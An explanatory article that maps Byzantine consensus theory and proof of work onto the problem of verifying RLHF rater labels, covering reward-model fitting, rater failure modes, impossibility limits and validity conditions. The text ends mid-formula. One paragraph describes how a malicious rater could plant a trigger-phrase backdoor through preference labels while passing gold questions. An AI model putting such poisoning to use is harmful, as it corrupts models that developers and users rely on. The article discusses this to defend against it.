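# Byzantine fault tolerance and proof of work as models for verifying human feedback in AI training

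## What is being compared, and why?

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to reach a common decision even when some of them fail in arbitrary ways, such as crashing or sending false messages, alone or in coordination. Proof of work is evidence that somebody spent computation, and it is hard to produce but easy to check. Bitcoin uses it to keep a shared ledger among strangers. Both ideas belong to distributed computing, the study of how separate machines work together. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a machine learning method that trains a model, typically a chatbot, towards answers that people prefer.

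Byzantine fault tolerance, proof of work and the verification of human feedback all address the problem of relying on strangers. An AI developer pays hundreds or thousands of people for their judgements. Some of them don't read the answers, some may paste the task into a chatbot, and a few might want to do damage. The developer usually can't tell which people are doing this. Distributed computing has theorems about situations much like this one, but it is not obvious how many of them apply to human feedback.

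Here, a rater is a person paid or asked to judge model outputs. A label is one recorded judgement, usually of which of two answers is better. The collector is whoever receives all the labels and combines them, either the developer or its contractor.

Developers now train AI on rewards that a program can compute, such as whether code passes its tests, as well as on human labels. But *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an engaging story as an example of what no such program can grade. It also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though they had the strongest models.

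### One label, from the click to the model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a comparison from the public dataset PRISM. Someone asked who the president of South Africa is. One model said Jacob Zuma, and another said Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

Rating screens differ in how much of that preference they record. Wang and colleagues offered six grades, from one answer being much better to the other being much better, plus an option to reject both. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF that an early Anthropic screen had eight grades and no tie. Lambert adds that almost everyone reduces the record to a single bit, chosen or rejected, for training.

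To turn such bits into scores, developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the answer the rater chose, $y_l$ for the other one, and $r(x,y)$ for a number, the reward, that stands for how good an answer is. Then

$$\Pr(\text{the rater picks } y_w) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

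If the two rewards are equal, the rater picks each answer with probability 50%. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the rater picks that answer with probability 73%, and if it is higher by 2, with probability 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change these probabilities.

Nobody observes the rewards, so the developer trains a reward model to estimate them. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all labels.

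In this fit, a surprising label has more effect than an expected one, whether it comes from an expert who spotted an error or from someone who clicked at random. Suppose the reward model already scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 points above the Zuma answer. Another label for the Ramaphosa answer widens the gap with a force of 0.12 (the slope of the log-likelihood at that point), while a label for the Zuma answer narrows it with a force of 0.88, about seven times as much.

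The last step changes the chatbot itself, which researchers call the policy, $\pi$. Training looks for the policy that earns the most reward without straying too far from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one, and $\tau$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. With $\tau = 0.5$, for example, a reward lead of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 7.4. Since the reward model also scores answers that no rater saw, a label about South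 Africa can affect replies about other countries. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the labels, but it uses the same Bradley–Terry formula.

The formula has no term for who the rater was. As Liu and colleagues point out, the standard model assumes that all raters share the same underlying preferences, so a doctor's label and a bored teenager's count equally in the sum.

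### Who sees the label, and how many raters judge each comparison

A rater's label usually goes to a contractor's system and then to the developer, and other raters don't see it. For Wang and colleagues, two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed over 6,400 raters from 77 countries or regions. Outsiders see even less than raters do. According to Lambert, rater instructions normally never leave the lab, and contracts often forbid releasing the data. Lambert also says that a typical contract costs about $500,000 and that the buyer throws out much of the first batches.

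The raters are not fully independent, though. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes OpenAI's researchers on the shared chat room where they answered raters' questions about edge cases in 2022. Anthropic's team kept a Slack channel for hard cases around the same time.

In many datasets, only one rater judges each comparison. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count one rater per prompt both in PRISM and in HH, the dataset Anthropic released in 2022. Their own dataset, in its February 2026 version, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters, with at least ten raters on 2,582 of the prompts. Wang and colleagues required three to five raters for every comparison. The MultiPref dataset has four, but *ResponseRank* (2025) kept only one of the four labels, chosen at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *Pairwise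 Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also describes a source dataset in which most comparisons had a single rater.

One rater per comparison is common in the open data, and careful collectors pay for three to five. No comparable figure appears to be public for the labels that the largest developers buy. Even academic reporting is incomplete. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 labelling tasks in language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that researchers described how they recruited raters for 90.4% of the tasks, but reported anything about how they trained them for only 18.7%. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no statistics on rater agreement in their methods sections.

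These numbers matter for the analogy because, in Coyne's outline of the pipeline, aggregation happens only if more than one rater judged the same output. With a single rater, there is no vote to protect. Labels are instead combined later, when the reward model is fitted and a label on one question is weighed against thousands of labels on other questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) treats that fit as an aggregation rule itself, which the developer chooses, often without noticing, by selecting a sampling scheme and a loss function.

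### The distributed-computing side

The standard setting has $n$ participants, called nodes, which exchange messages according to a protocol. At most $f$ of them are faulty, and nobody knows in advance which ones. A Byzantine fault is any kind of misbehaviour. For example, a faulty node may stop sending messages, send yes to one neighbour and no to another, or coordinate its lies with other faulty nodes. If $f$ is small enough (below a third of $n$ in the basic case), a good protocol guarantees, among other things, that all honest nodes reach the same decision and that this decision is acceptable given the honest nodes' inputs. The second guarantee is called validity.

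All of this assumes a membership list. On an open network, one party can create enough identities to pose as most of the participants, which is called a Sybil attack, and "fewer than a third" then means very little. Bitcoin ties influence to computing power instead of identities. To add a block of transactions to the ledger, a machine must first solve a hash puzzle by trial and error. Every other machine can check the solution almost instantly, and the winner receives a block reward in new bitcoins.

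The table below pairs parts of one field with parts of the other. Each pairing is a hypothesis to test, and there is already at least one reason to doubt it.

| Distributed computing | Collecting labels | Hypothesis to be tested | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | Rater | Raters divide into honest and faulty, and only the number of faulty ones matters | An honest rater can be wrong, and honest raters can disagree |
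| Message | Label | Labels from several raters can serve as checks on one another | Many comparisons have only one label |
| Protocol | Aggregation rule | Some rule gives a sound result as long as faulty raters stay below a known share | The collector needs accuracy; agreement among raters may not supply it |
| Hash puzzle | Human effort | Careful judgement leaves evidence that is cheap to check | Checking a judgement may take as much work as making it |
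| Block reward | Pay | Pay can make honest work the most profitable choice | The collector often pays without knowing whether the work was careful |

The protocol row doesn't show what is probably the largest difference, which is that labelling has someone in charge. Nodes need a protocol because they have no central authority. In labelling, every label goes to one collector, and whatever the collector computes from the labels is the decision. Raters don't have to agree with one another or even learn the outcome. A faulty rater can't send conflicting reports to other raters, because raters report only to the collector. Labelling therefore avoids much of the difficulty that the Byzantine theorems address. The remaining problem is closer to a statistical one, of how good an estimate a trusted party can make when some of the inputs are bad.

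The comparisons in the hash-puzzle and block-reward rows either both hold or both fail. A Bitcoin miner who submits an invalid block earns nothing because the other nodes check it and reject it, whereas a rater who submits a thoughtless label is usually still paid. Zhang and colleagues paid raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and also used a training phase, attention tests and human audits of raters' written reasons. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) observe in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters paid per example have an incentive to cut corners. Collectors can also mix in gold questions, whose answers they already know, or screen raters by how often they agree with the collectors' own judgements. Coyne reports that OpenAI in 2022 leaned towards rejecting candidates who agreed with its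 researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic applied no such filter that year and banned only a small number of raters whose work was very poor.

### Four failures that the word "Byzantine" merges

A Byzantine fault is any misbehaviour, so a theorem that covers Byzantine faults covers carelessness, malice, collusion and fake accounts alike. That generality is useful in a theorem, but someone collecting feedback needs to distinguish these problems when deciding what to spend money on, because they leave different traces in the data and call for different remedies.

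The ordinary fault in human feedback is carelessness. Casper and colleagues list lack of interest, fading attention and time pressure among its causes, and add that knowledge workers increasingly hand their tasks to chatbots. (Wang and colleagues prohibited their raters from using such tools.) Liu and colleagues review a common refinement of the Bradley–Terry formula that gives each rater a reliability $\beta$ and sets the probability of choosing $y_w$ to $\sigma\big(\beta\,(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))\big)$. At $\beta = 0$ the rater chooses at random. Random choices weaken the signal, but if they are independent they don't bias it, and buying more labels helps.

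A malicious rater can have an excellent $\beta$. Casper and colleagues describe a rater who plants a backdoor in the model by preferring harmful behaviour whenever a certain trigger phrase appears in the conversation. Such a rater could answer every other comparison conscientiously and pass the gold questions. In 2023 they were unsure how practical the attack is against RLHF, although they cite a similar attack on instruction tuning, a related training method, that worked with very few examples. A single reliability score per rater is unsuited to catching this attack, because a handful of harmful labels barely changes the rater's average.

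When raters collude, their agreement is no longer good evidence that their labels are right. For each comparison, Wang and colleagues average the three labels that agree most with one another and drop the rest. This seems sensible when one or two of five raters are careless, but if three have settled on an answer beforehand, the same rule would discard the two honest labels as outliers. Labels can also move together without collusion. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions may correlate raters' errors and so shrink the effective sample size. Whoever collects the labels could have trouble telling a group of tired raters from a group that is colluding.

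Fake accounts multiply the effect of their owner's behaviour, whether or not the owner is hostile. A person who runs five accounts to earn five wages and clicks carelessly on each has committed a Sybil attack without any interest in the model. Colluding raters, by contrast, may all be real people with verified passports, and identity checks would not stop them. The risk also depends on how the collector recruits. A contractor's vetted pool resembles a network with a membership list, while collecting labels from the general public is closer to Bitcoin's open network. *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows unvetted users answers from two models, one known to be stronger, and uses their choices to estimate how reliable their labels are. This works somewhat like a gold question. It tests the quality of an account's judgements but does not show whether five good accounts belong to five people.

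No paper appears to work out the whole analogy, but several literatures address parts of it. Research on crowdsourcing, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) connects to RLHF, estimates how reliable each rater is and weights the votes accordingly. Economists assume that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. Rawat sets out their tools, including peer prediction, which pays raters according to how their reports compare with other people's. Research on robust training focuses on the labels and mostly ignores who gave them. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) treat corrupted labels as rare outliers. They prove that, under certain conditions, their method recovers the true reward if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the total. That guarantee doesn't cover a constant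 1% of dishonest labels, whereas the Byzantine theorems allow for a fixed share of dishonest participants.

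## What do the Byzantine fault tolerance theorems prove?

In the basic setting, the one-third limit on faulty nodes arises because they can tell different nodes different things. Under more favourable assumptions, the limit is one half, and it arises because faulty nodes can tell every node the same lie. Raters report only to the collector, so whether a limit applies to labelling depends more on how it is proved than on the fraction itself.

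### Agreement, termination and validity

In the standard problem, each of $n$ nodes starts with an input, say 0 or 1, and at most $f$ of the nodes are faulty. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) lists three properties a protocol must have. Termination means that every honest node eventually decides on a value, and agreement means that no two honest nodes decide on different values. A protocol could satisfy both by having every node output 0 whatever the inputs, so the third property, validity, ties the decision to the honest nodes' inputs.

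The most common validity condition, strong validity, requires that if all honest nodes have the same input, they decide on that input. Weak validity requires this only when no node is faulty. If honest nodes start with different inputs, both conditions permit any decision, which is a problem when the nodes represent raters, who often disagree in good faith.

The classic proofs concern broadcast, a related task in which one node sends a value to the others. All honest nodes must end up with the same value, and if the sender is honest, that value must be the sender's. Cohen, Keidar and Spiegelman (2022) explain in *Make Every Word Count* that a protocol for agreement with strong validity would also solve broadcast. The sender sends its value to every node, and the nodes then run the agreement protocol on whatever they received. So wherever broadcast is impossible, agreement with strong validity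 is impossible too.

### Three generals and one traitor

Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved the one-third limit in 1980, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Two years later, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, they retold it as a story about an army camped around an enemy city. A commander orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat. They communicate only by messenger, and each lieutenant can tell the other which order he received. One of the three may be a traitor. Honest lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is honest, they must obey him.

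| Traitor | What Lieutenant 1 hears | What Lieutenant 2 hears | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | Commander: "attack". Lieutenant 2: "he told me to retreat" | (doesn't matter) | Lieutenant 1 must attack |
| Lieutenant 1 | (doesn't matter) | Commander: "retreat". Lieutenant 1: "he told me to attack" | Lieutenant 2 must retreat |
| Commander | Commander: "attack". Lieutenant 2: "he told me to retreat" | Commander: "retreat". Lieutenant 1: "he told me to attack" | Both must do the same thing |

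Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages whether the traitor is Lieutenant 2 or the commander. He has to attack if it is Lieutenant 2, and since he can't tell these cases apart, he attacks in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 retreats. So when the commander is the traitor, one lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, and they fail to agree.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be suspicious of reasoning this informal, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The 1980 paper by Pease and colleagues proves rigorously that even infinitely many further messages don't help. The limit also holds for approximate agreement, where the lieutenants only need to attack within ten minutes of each other. According to a later note on the 1980 paper, the result was a surprise because people had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

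The impossibility result for three generals extends to any number of nodes. If some protocol let $3f$ nodes tolerate $f$ faulty ones, three generals could run it by each simulating $f$ of the nodes. A single traitor would then control at most $f$ nodes, which the protocol tolerates, so the three generals would have a solution. Since they can't have one, no such protocol exists, and $n$ must be at least $3f+1$.

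### Four nodes are enough for one traitor

With a third lieutenant, one round of relaying solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander told him, and then follows the majority of the three reports he has.

If the commander is honest and orders an attack, Lieutenant 3 may lie about it, but Lieutenant 1 still receives "attack" from the commander and Lieutenant 2, and "retreat" only from Lieutenant 3. He follows the majority and attacks, and so does Lieutenant 2. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are honest. Suppose he orders two of them to attack and one to retreat. After they relay their orders to each other, all three have two "attacks" and one "retreat", so they all attack. If there were more than two possible orders, he could send each lieutenant a different one. There would then be no majority, and all three would follow the same default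 order.

To reach a joint decision from four inputs, the nodes run this procedure four times, with each node acting as commander once. Every honest node ends up with the same list of four values and takes the majority. If the three honest nodes all started with 1, the list has at least three 1s, so strong validity holds. Tolerating more traitors takes more rounds in which nodes relay what others told them. Dolev and Strong prove in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* that no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than $f+1$ rounds.

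Protocols can also count votes. With $n = 3f+1$ nodes, let a node accept a value once $2f+1$ nodes have voted for it. Any two groups of $2f+1$ nodes share at least

$$(2f+1)+(2f+1)-(3f+1) = f+1$$

members, and at least one of those is honest. Since an honest node votes only once, two different values can't both collect $2f+1$ votes. This is the quorum intersection argument, and Pease and colleagues already used a form of it in 1980. The threshold is also within reach, because there are at least $2f+1$ honest nodes even if every faulty one stays silent.

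With 100 nodes and 33 of them faulty, a node needs 67 votes to decide on a value. Any two sets of 67 nodes share at least 34, so at least one shared node is honest. With 99 nodes, 33 of them faulty, a node can count on hearing from only 66, and two sets of 66 might share only the 33 faulty nodes, which can vote both ways. The overlap prevents conflicting decisions but doesn't guarantee a decision. If the honest votes split, it's possible that no value reaches 67, and the protocol then needs further rounds.

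### How signatures and timing move the limit

The proofs above assume unsigned messages that arrive within a known time. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) gives results for other assumptions. The table combines those results with the limit for strong validity that Cohen and colleagues state.

| How long messages can take | Without signatures | With signatures |
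|---|---|---|
| At most a known time (synchrony) | $n \ge 3f+1$ | Broadcast: any number of faulty nodes. Agreement with strong validity: $n \ge 2f+1$ |
| At most some time, but nobody knows the limit or when it starts to hold (partial synchrony) | $n \ge 3f+1$ | $n \ge 3f+1$ |
| Any finite time (asynchrony) | No deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision, even if only one node may crash | The same |

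The three-generals argument fails if messages are signed. A lieutenant can no longer forge an order from the commander, and the lieutenants can catch a commander who signs two different orders by comparing them. In *Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement*, Dolev and Strong (1983) used signatures to build a broadcast protocol that tolerates any number of faulty nodes. As the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains, the protocol had to handle a faulty sender that stays silent until the last round and then sends a signed value to only a few nodes, too late for them to pass it on.

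Their protocol therefore runs for $f+1$ rounds, and each node adds its own signature when it forwards a value. In round $k$, a node accepts a value only if it carries $k$ different signatures, starting with the sender's. A value accepted in the last round carries $f+1$ signatures, at least one of which is from an honest node that has already forwarded the value to everyone. After the last round, a node that has accepted no value or several values chooses a default.

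Agreement with strong validity still needs an honest majority, because a signature proves who sent a message but not that the message is true. Suppose $n = 2f$, and half of the nodes report the input 0 while the other half report 1. If the nodes reporting 1 are faulty, the honest ones must decide 0. If the nodes reporting 0 are faulty, the honest ones must decide 1. In both cases the faulty nodes follow the protocol and lie only about their inputs. If no node is faulty and the inputs really are split, every node sees the same messages as before, so the nodes reporting 0 decide 0 and those reporting 1 decide 1, which breaks agreement.

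Without any limit on delays, a node can't tell whether another has crashed or is slow. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), proved that this uncertainty alone makes it impossible to guarantee a decision. The result is known as FLP, after their initials. A state is open if both 0 and 1 are still possible outcomes. At least one starting state must be open. If none were, one could start with inputs that lead to 0 and change them one at a time until they lead to 1, and at some point changing a single node's input would flip the outcome. But that node might crash before sending anything, and the others would then decide the same way regardless of its input.

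Fischer and colleagues then show that from any open state, the network can deliver the oldest waiting message, perhaps after some others, and reach another open state. The network can repeat this forever, eventually delivering every message without the nodes ever deciding. Fischer and colleagues add that this doesn't make the problem unsolvable in practice. For example, a protocol can settle for deciding with probability 1 or make assumptions about timing.

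Dwork and colleagues found that assuming partial synchrony makes agreement possible again, but only with $n \ge 3f+1$, and that signatures don't lower this minimum. A node can't safely wait for more than $n-f$ votes, since the other $f$ nodes may never answer. Any two groups of $n-f$ nodes must therefore have an honest member in common, or they could make conflicting decisions before hearing from each other.

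Civit and colleagues prove that in partial synchrony, no useful validity condition is weak enough to permit more faults. They define a validity condition as any rule that assigns acceptable decisions to each possible set of honest inputs. If $n \le 3f$, a protocol can meet only trivial conditions, under which some fixed value is acceptable whatever the honest nodes' inputs are.

Their argument is easiest to follow with six nodes, two of which may be faulty. Suppose that when nodes 5 and 6 are silent, the other four decide 0. Suppose also that when nodes 1 and 2 are silent, the other four decide 1, on whatever inputs they have. Nodes 3 and 4 could then be the faulty pair, behaving toward nodes 1 and 2 as in the first scenario and toward nodes 5 and 6 as in the second. If the network also delayed all messages between those two pairs, nodes 1 and 2 would decide 0, and nodes 5 and 6 would decide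 1. To preserve agreement, the protocol must produce 0 in both scenarios, regardless of the inputs. The rest of the proof extends this to every other combination of honest nodes.

### What changes with a single collector

In *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012) attribute the one-third limit to equivocation, which means sending different messages to different recipients. They note that $n > 2f$ is enough if every message goes out on a channel that everyone hears. A single collector is in an even better position, because there is no other recipient who could be sent a different message.

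Agreement therefore holds automatically, and termination requires only a deadline. The collector can't tell a slow rater from one who has quit, but there is no second collector whose guess could differ. Using a collector also takes far fewer messages. Civit and colleagues show that in partial synchrony, any protocol with a non-trivial validity condition sometimes needs more than $(f/2)^2$ messages from honest nodes. For $f = 1{,}000$ that is over 250,000 messages, whereas 3,001 raters can send a collector their labels on one comparison in 3,001 messages.

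The remaining requirement is validity, which still needs fewer than half of the raters to be faulty. If the collector receives two labels for each answer, and either pair of raters may be faulty, no rule is right in both cases. If $n \ge 2f+1$, a simple majority vote recovers any label on which the honest raters are unanimous. Five raters can therefore include two faulty ones, compared with one under the one-third limit, and three raters can include one, compared with none. When only one rater judges a comparison, as in much of the open data, neither limit allows that rater to be faulty.

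These limits apply to the raters of each comparison, not to the whole pool. If 30% of a large pool colludes and the collector draws five raters at random, colluders will be the majority on about 16% of comparisons. The one-half limit also assumes that the collector has no information except the labels. A gold question adds outside information and could reveal which pair is faulty, unless the faulty raters recognise it or answer it correctly on purpose.

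The single collector is also a weakness, because everybody has to trust it. A contractor that altered labels before they reached the developer could override any honest majority of raters.

### When the one-third limit comes back

The one-third limit returns, even without equivocation, if the collector does not wait for every rater. Suppose it closes each comparison after $n-f$ labels because up to $f$ raters may never answer. All $f$ faulty raters may be among those who answered, which leaves $n-2f$ honest labels. These outnumber the faulty labels only if $n > 3f$. With five raters, two of them faulty, the collector would close the comparison after three labels, two of which could be false. This could easily happen if the faulty raters click at random or use a chatbot, since they would tend to finish first. Waiting for everyone restores the one-half limit, provided that the honest raters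 eventually answer.

It would also return if there were several collectors that didn't trust one another. For example, rival labs might share a pool of raters and want to end up with identical datasets. A rater could then send different labels to different labs, and a dishonest lab could lie about what it received. Lamport and colleagues discuss nearly the same situation, in which several processors read one faulty input device, such as a radar. Even connecting all the processors to one wire doesn't guarantee that they read the same value, because some may read a weak signal as 0 and others as 1.

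In that arrangement the labs have to agree, so the one-third limit applies to them and not to the raters. Without signatures, it takes four labs to tolerate one dishonest one. The labs end up with the same dataset, but it may not be correct. Lamport and colleagues note that a protocol can make all processors use the same value from an input device, but that value may be meaningless. Each lab would still need a majority of honest raters on every comparison.

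If raters signed their labels and the labs kept to reliable deadlines, Dolev and Strong's protocol would let the honest labs agree no matter how many of the others were dishonest. That guarantee covers only labs that are online throughout. Decentralized Thoughts points out that the protocol fails for passive or offline clients once half of the servers are faulty, because a server can't prove to them when a message arrived. An auditor who downloads the dataset a month later would be an offline client.

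If the labs can't rely on deadlines, signatures alone leave the limit at one third. Clement, Junqueira and colleagues show in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* that preventing equivocation alone doesn't raise that limit either in an asynchronous network, because a faulty node can still misreport what others told it. They proved this for reliable broadcast, which doesn't require a decision when the sender is faulty, so the FLP result doesn't apply. Combining signatures with a ban on equivocation reduces the requirement to $2f+1$ nodes.

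Collusion doesn't change any of these numbers, because the proofs already allow the faulty nodes to share everything they know and follow a common plan. Lamport and colleagues even let traitors forge one another's signatures. Colluding raters are therefore no harder to withstand than the same number of independent saboteurs in the worst case. But the theorems take $f$ as given, and the collector can't tell from the labels alone when colluders have become the majority.

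## What counts as a right answer when honest raters disagree?

Strong validity requires the output to match the honest raters' label only when they all gave the same one. If four honest raters prefer answer A and a fifth prefers B, a rule that outputs B still satisfies strong validity.

### How often do raters agree?

OpenAI's researchers reported in 2022 that the raters who labelled data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Newer figures are scarce, partly because few RLHF papers report agreement.

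Suppose every label is a choice between two answers and 27% of pairs of raters disagree. When three raters aren't unanimous, they split 2–1, so two of the three pairs disagree. Three raters must split on $0.27 \times 3/2$, or about 40%, of comparisons. With five raters, a 4–1 split produces four disagreeing pairs out of ten and a 3–2 split produces six, so between 45% and 68% of comparisons lack unanimity. Strong validity doesn't constrain the result for any of these split comparisons. Some of the disagreement at OpenAI must have come from carelessness, so honest raters probably agree a little more often than this. They would match less often if they chose among six grades instead of two answers.

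### Requiring an answer that some honest rater gave

*Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues) gives the example of sensors agreeing on a room's temperature. No two honest readings are quite the same because of small measurement errors, so strong validity would allow the sensors to adopt a faulty sensor's reading. An obvious fix is to require that the decision be some honest participant's input.

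This requirement changes nothing when there are only two possible values. If the honest raters split between A and B, both answers are honest inputs, so either is acceptable. The requirement matters when there are more values, but meeting it then takes more honest participants. Neiger (1993) showed in *Distributed Consensus Revisited* that the number needed depends on how many values are possible.

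A five-point scale shows why. Suppose ten raters, two of them faulty, score an answer, and each of the five scores comes from two raters. Whichever score the collector picks, the two raters who gave it may be the faulty ones. With an eleventh rater, some score must have at least three votes, and at least one of those is honest. In general, $m$ possible values and $t$ faulty raters require at least $mt+1$ raters. On a five-point scale that is 6 raters to withstand one faulty rater and 11 to withstand two, whereas strong validity needs 3 and 5. (Here $t$ is the limit on faulty participants, called $f$ above.)

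Even this minimum was hard to reach in a network. In *Efficient and Player-Optimal Strong Consensus*, Fitzi and Garay (2002) note that the only earlier solution with the fewest possible participants could take exponential computation and communication, and they present efficient solutions.

Even with enough raters, the collector could choose a score that one eccentric honest rater gave and eight others rejected. *Efficient Player-Optimal Protocols For Strong And Differential Consensus* (2003) limits this by requiring that no other value have more than $\delta$ more honest supporters than the chosen one. A collector that picks the most common label achieves $\delta = t$, because $t$ faulty labels can close a gap of at most $t$. This is useful even for a choice between two answers. With 100 raters, 10 of them faulty, an honest split of 51 to 39 is safe, since the worst reported result is 51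 to 49. An honest split of 48 to 42 is unsafe because the faulty raters could turn it into 48 to 52.

The collector could also pick one label at random. With 10% of raters faulty, the result is an honest rater's label at least 90% of the time, however many values the scale has. Goren, Moses and Spiegelman (2020), in *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement*, prove that in an asynchronous network no protocol can guarantee a probability above about $1 - f/(n-t)$, where $f$ is now the actual number of faulty participants. If a collector closes a comparison after 67 of 100 labels, and those 67 include labels from all 33 faulty raters, the limit is about 51%. Random choice also lets the reward model learn how divided people are. If 60% of honest raters prefer A, about 60% of the honest labels it picks will be for A, whereas a majority vote would record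 A every time.

Constantinescu and colleagues also mention allowing "no decision" as an output. A collector could discard any comparison on which no label has more than $t$ votes. This would protect it from labels that only faulty raters gave, but the discarded comparisons would mostly be those on which people really disagree.

### Scores with a middle

If labels are scores, the collector can aim for the middle of the honest ones. *Byzantine Agreement with Median Validity* (Stolz and Wattenhofer, 2016) requires a decision close to the honest median. The allowed distance from that median grows with the number of faults the protocol has to tolerate. The protocol must output the true median if it tolerates no faults, and it must still stay within the range of the honest inputs if it tolerates the maximum number. Tolerating $t$ faults takes $n \ge 3t+1$ participants and $t+1$ phases.

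A collector can take the median of all the scores it receives. Suppose five honest raters score a reply's harmfulness 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, with a median of 3. If two faulty raters both report 5, the median of all seven scores is 4, the next honest score up. In general, $t$ faulty scores move the median by at most $t/2$ places in the sorted list of honest scores.

Interval validity extends this from the median to any other rank. The slides *Interval Validity* give the example of an auction whose participants want to agree on the second-highest bid. The $k$-th lowest honest bid always lies between the $k$-th and the $(k+t)$-th lowest of all the bids received, so choosing the bid halfway between those ranks is off by at most $t/2$ places. A collector that wants to be cautious about harm could use the same method to approximate the second-harshest honest score.

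This requires far fewer raters than insisting on an exact honest input, but it only makes sense for values that have an order. As Constantinescu and colleagues point out, a range of honest inputs means nothing in an election where the numbers are just labels for candidates. The same is true when raters choose among three chatbot replies, since reply B isn't a compromise between A and C.

### Rankings

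Melnyk, Wang and Wattenhofer (2018), in *Byzantine Preferential Voting*, consider participants who each rank several candidates, much as a rater might rank several replies. They propose a condition called Pareto-validity, which requires the final ranking to place A above B if every honest participant does. This is strong validity applied to each pair separately, so it can still constrain how some pairs are ranked when honest raters disagree about others.

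By Arrow's theorem, a voting rule for three or more candidates can't satisfy the Pareto condition and also make the order of A and B depend only on how voters rank those two, unless it always follows one particular voter. In a Byzantine setting, that voter might be faulty. Melnyk and colleagues keep the Pareto condition and give up the second requirement.

Settling each pair of replies by majority vote doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose three raters submit the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. A reward model can't output a cycle, because it gives each reply a single number. If these were the only labels, the best Bradley–Terry fit would give all three replies equal rewards, as if no rater had a preference.

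In each round of Melnyk and colleagues' algorithm, every participant sends its ranking to the others. A participant that sees A above B in at least $n-t$ rankings, rather than a simple majority, proposes that order. One that receives at least $t+1$ proposals for an order adopts it in its own ranking. Then a preselected leader sends out a ranking, which the others accept if it respects the orders they have fixed. The algorithm runs for $t+1$ rounds with a new leader each time, so at least one leader is honest. Repeatedly choosing the top candidate and removing it would also work, but would take $(m-1)(t+1)$ rounds for $m$ candidates.

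Melnyk and colleagues state that their algorithm achieves Pareto-validity whenever $t < n/3$. That limit is correct for three candidates and a single collector. If the collector fixes the order of a pair only when at least $n-t$ rankings share it, a cycle of three pairs needs at least $3(n-t)$ appearances in total. Each ranking can contain at most two of the three pairs, so there are at most $2n$ appearances. A cycle is therefore impossible if $n > 3t$.

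With four candidates the limit fails, even for a collector that sees everything. Take four raters, one of whom may be faulty:

| Rater | Ranking | If this rater is faulty, all the honest raters put |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | D above A |
| 2 | B, C, D, A | A above B |
| 3 | C, D, A, B | B above C |
| 4 | D, A, B, C | C above D |

The collector doesn't know who is faulty, so it would have to respect all four pairs, which form a cycle. The proof by Melnyk and colleagues covers only cycles of three candidates and misses this longer one. The same construction works for any number of candidates, so Pareto-validity for $m$ candidates needs more than $mt$ raters. The counting argument shows that this is enough for a single collector. Ranking five replies therefore takes as many raters as finding an honest score on a five-point scale, which is 11 if two are faulty.

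Pareto-validity still leaves open every pair on which honest raters differ. For those, Melnyk and colleagues turn to the Kemeny median, the ranking that contradicts the raters as little as possible. Its cost is the number of pairs on which it disagrees with a rater's ranking, added up over all raters. Faulty raters can keep the collector from finding the honest raters' Kemeny median, and Melnyk and colleagues prove how much damage is unavoidable. With $k = n/t$, no deterministic rule can guarantee a cost below

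$$\frac{k}{k-2}$$

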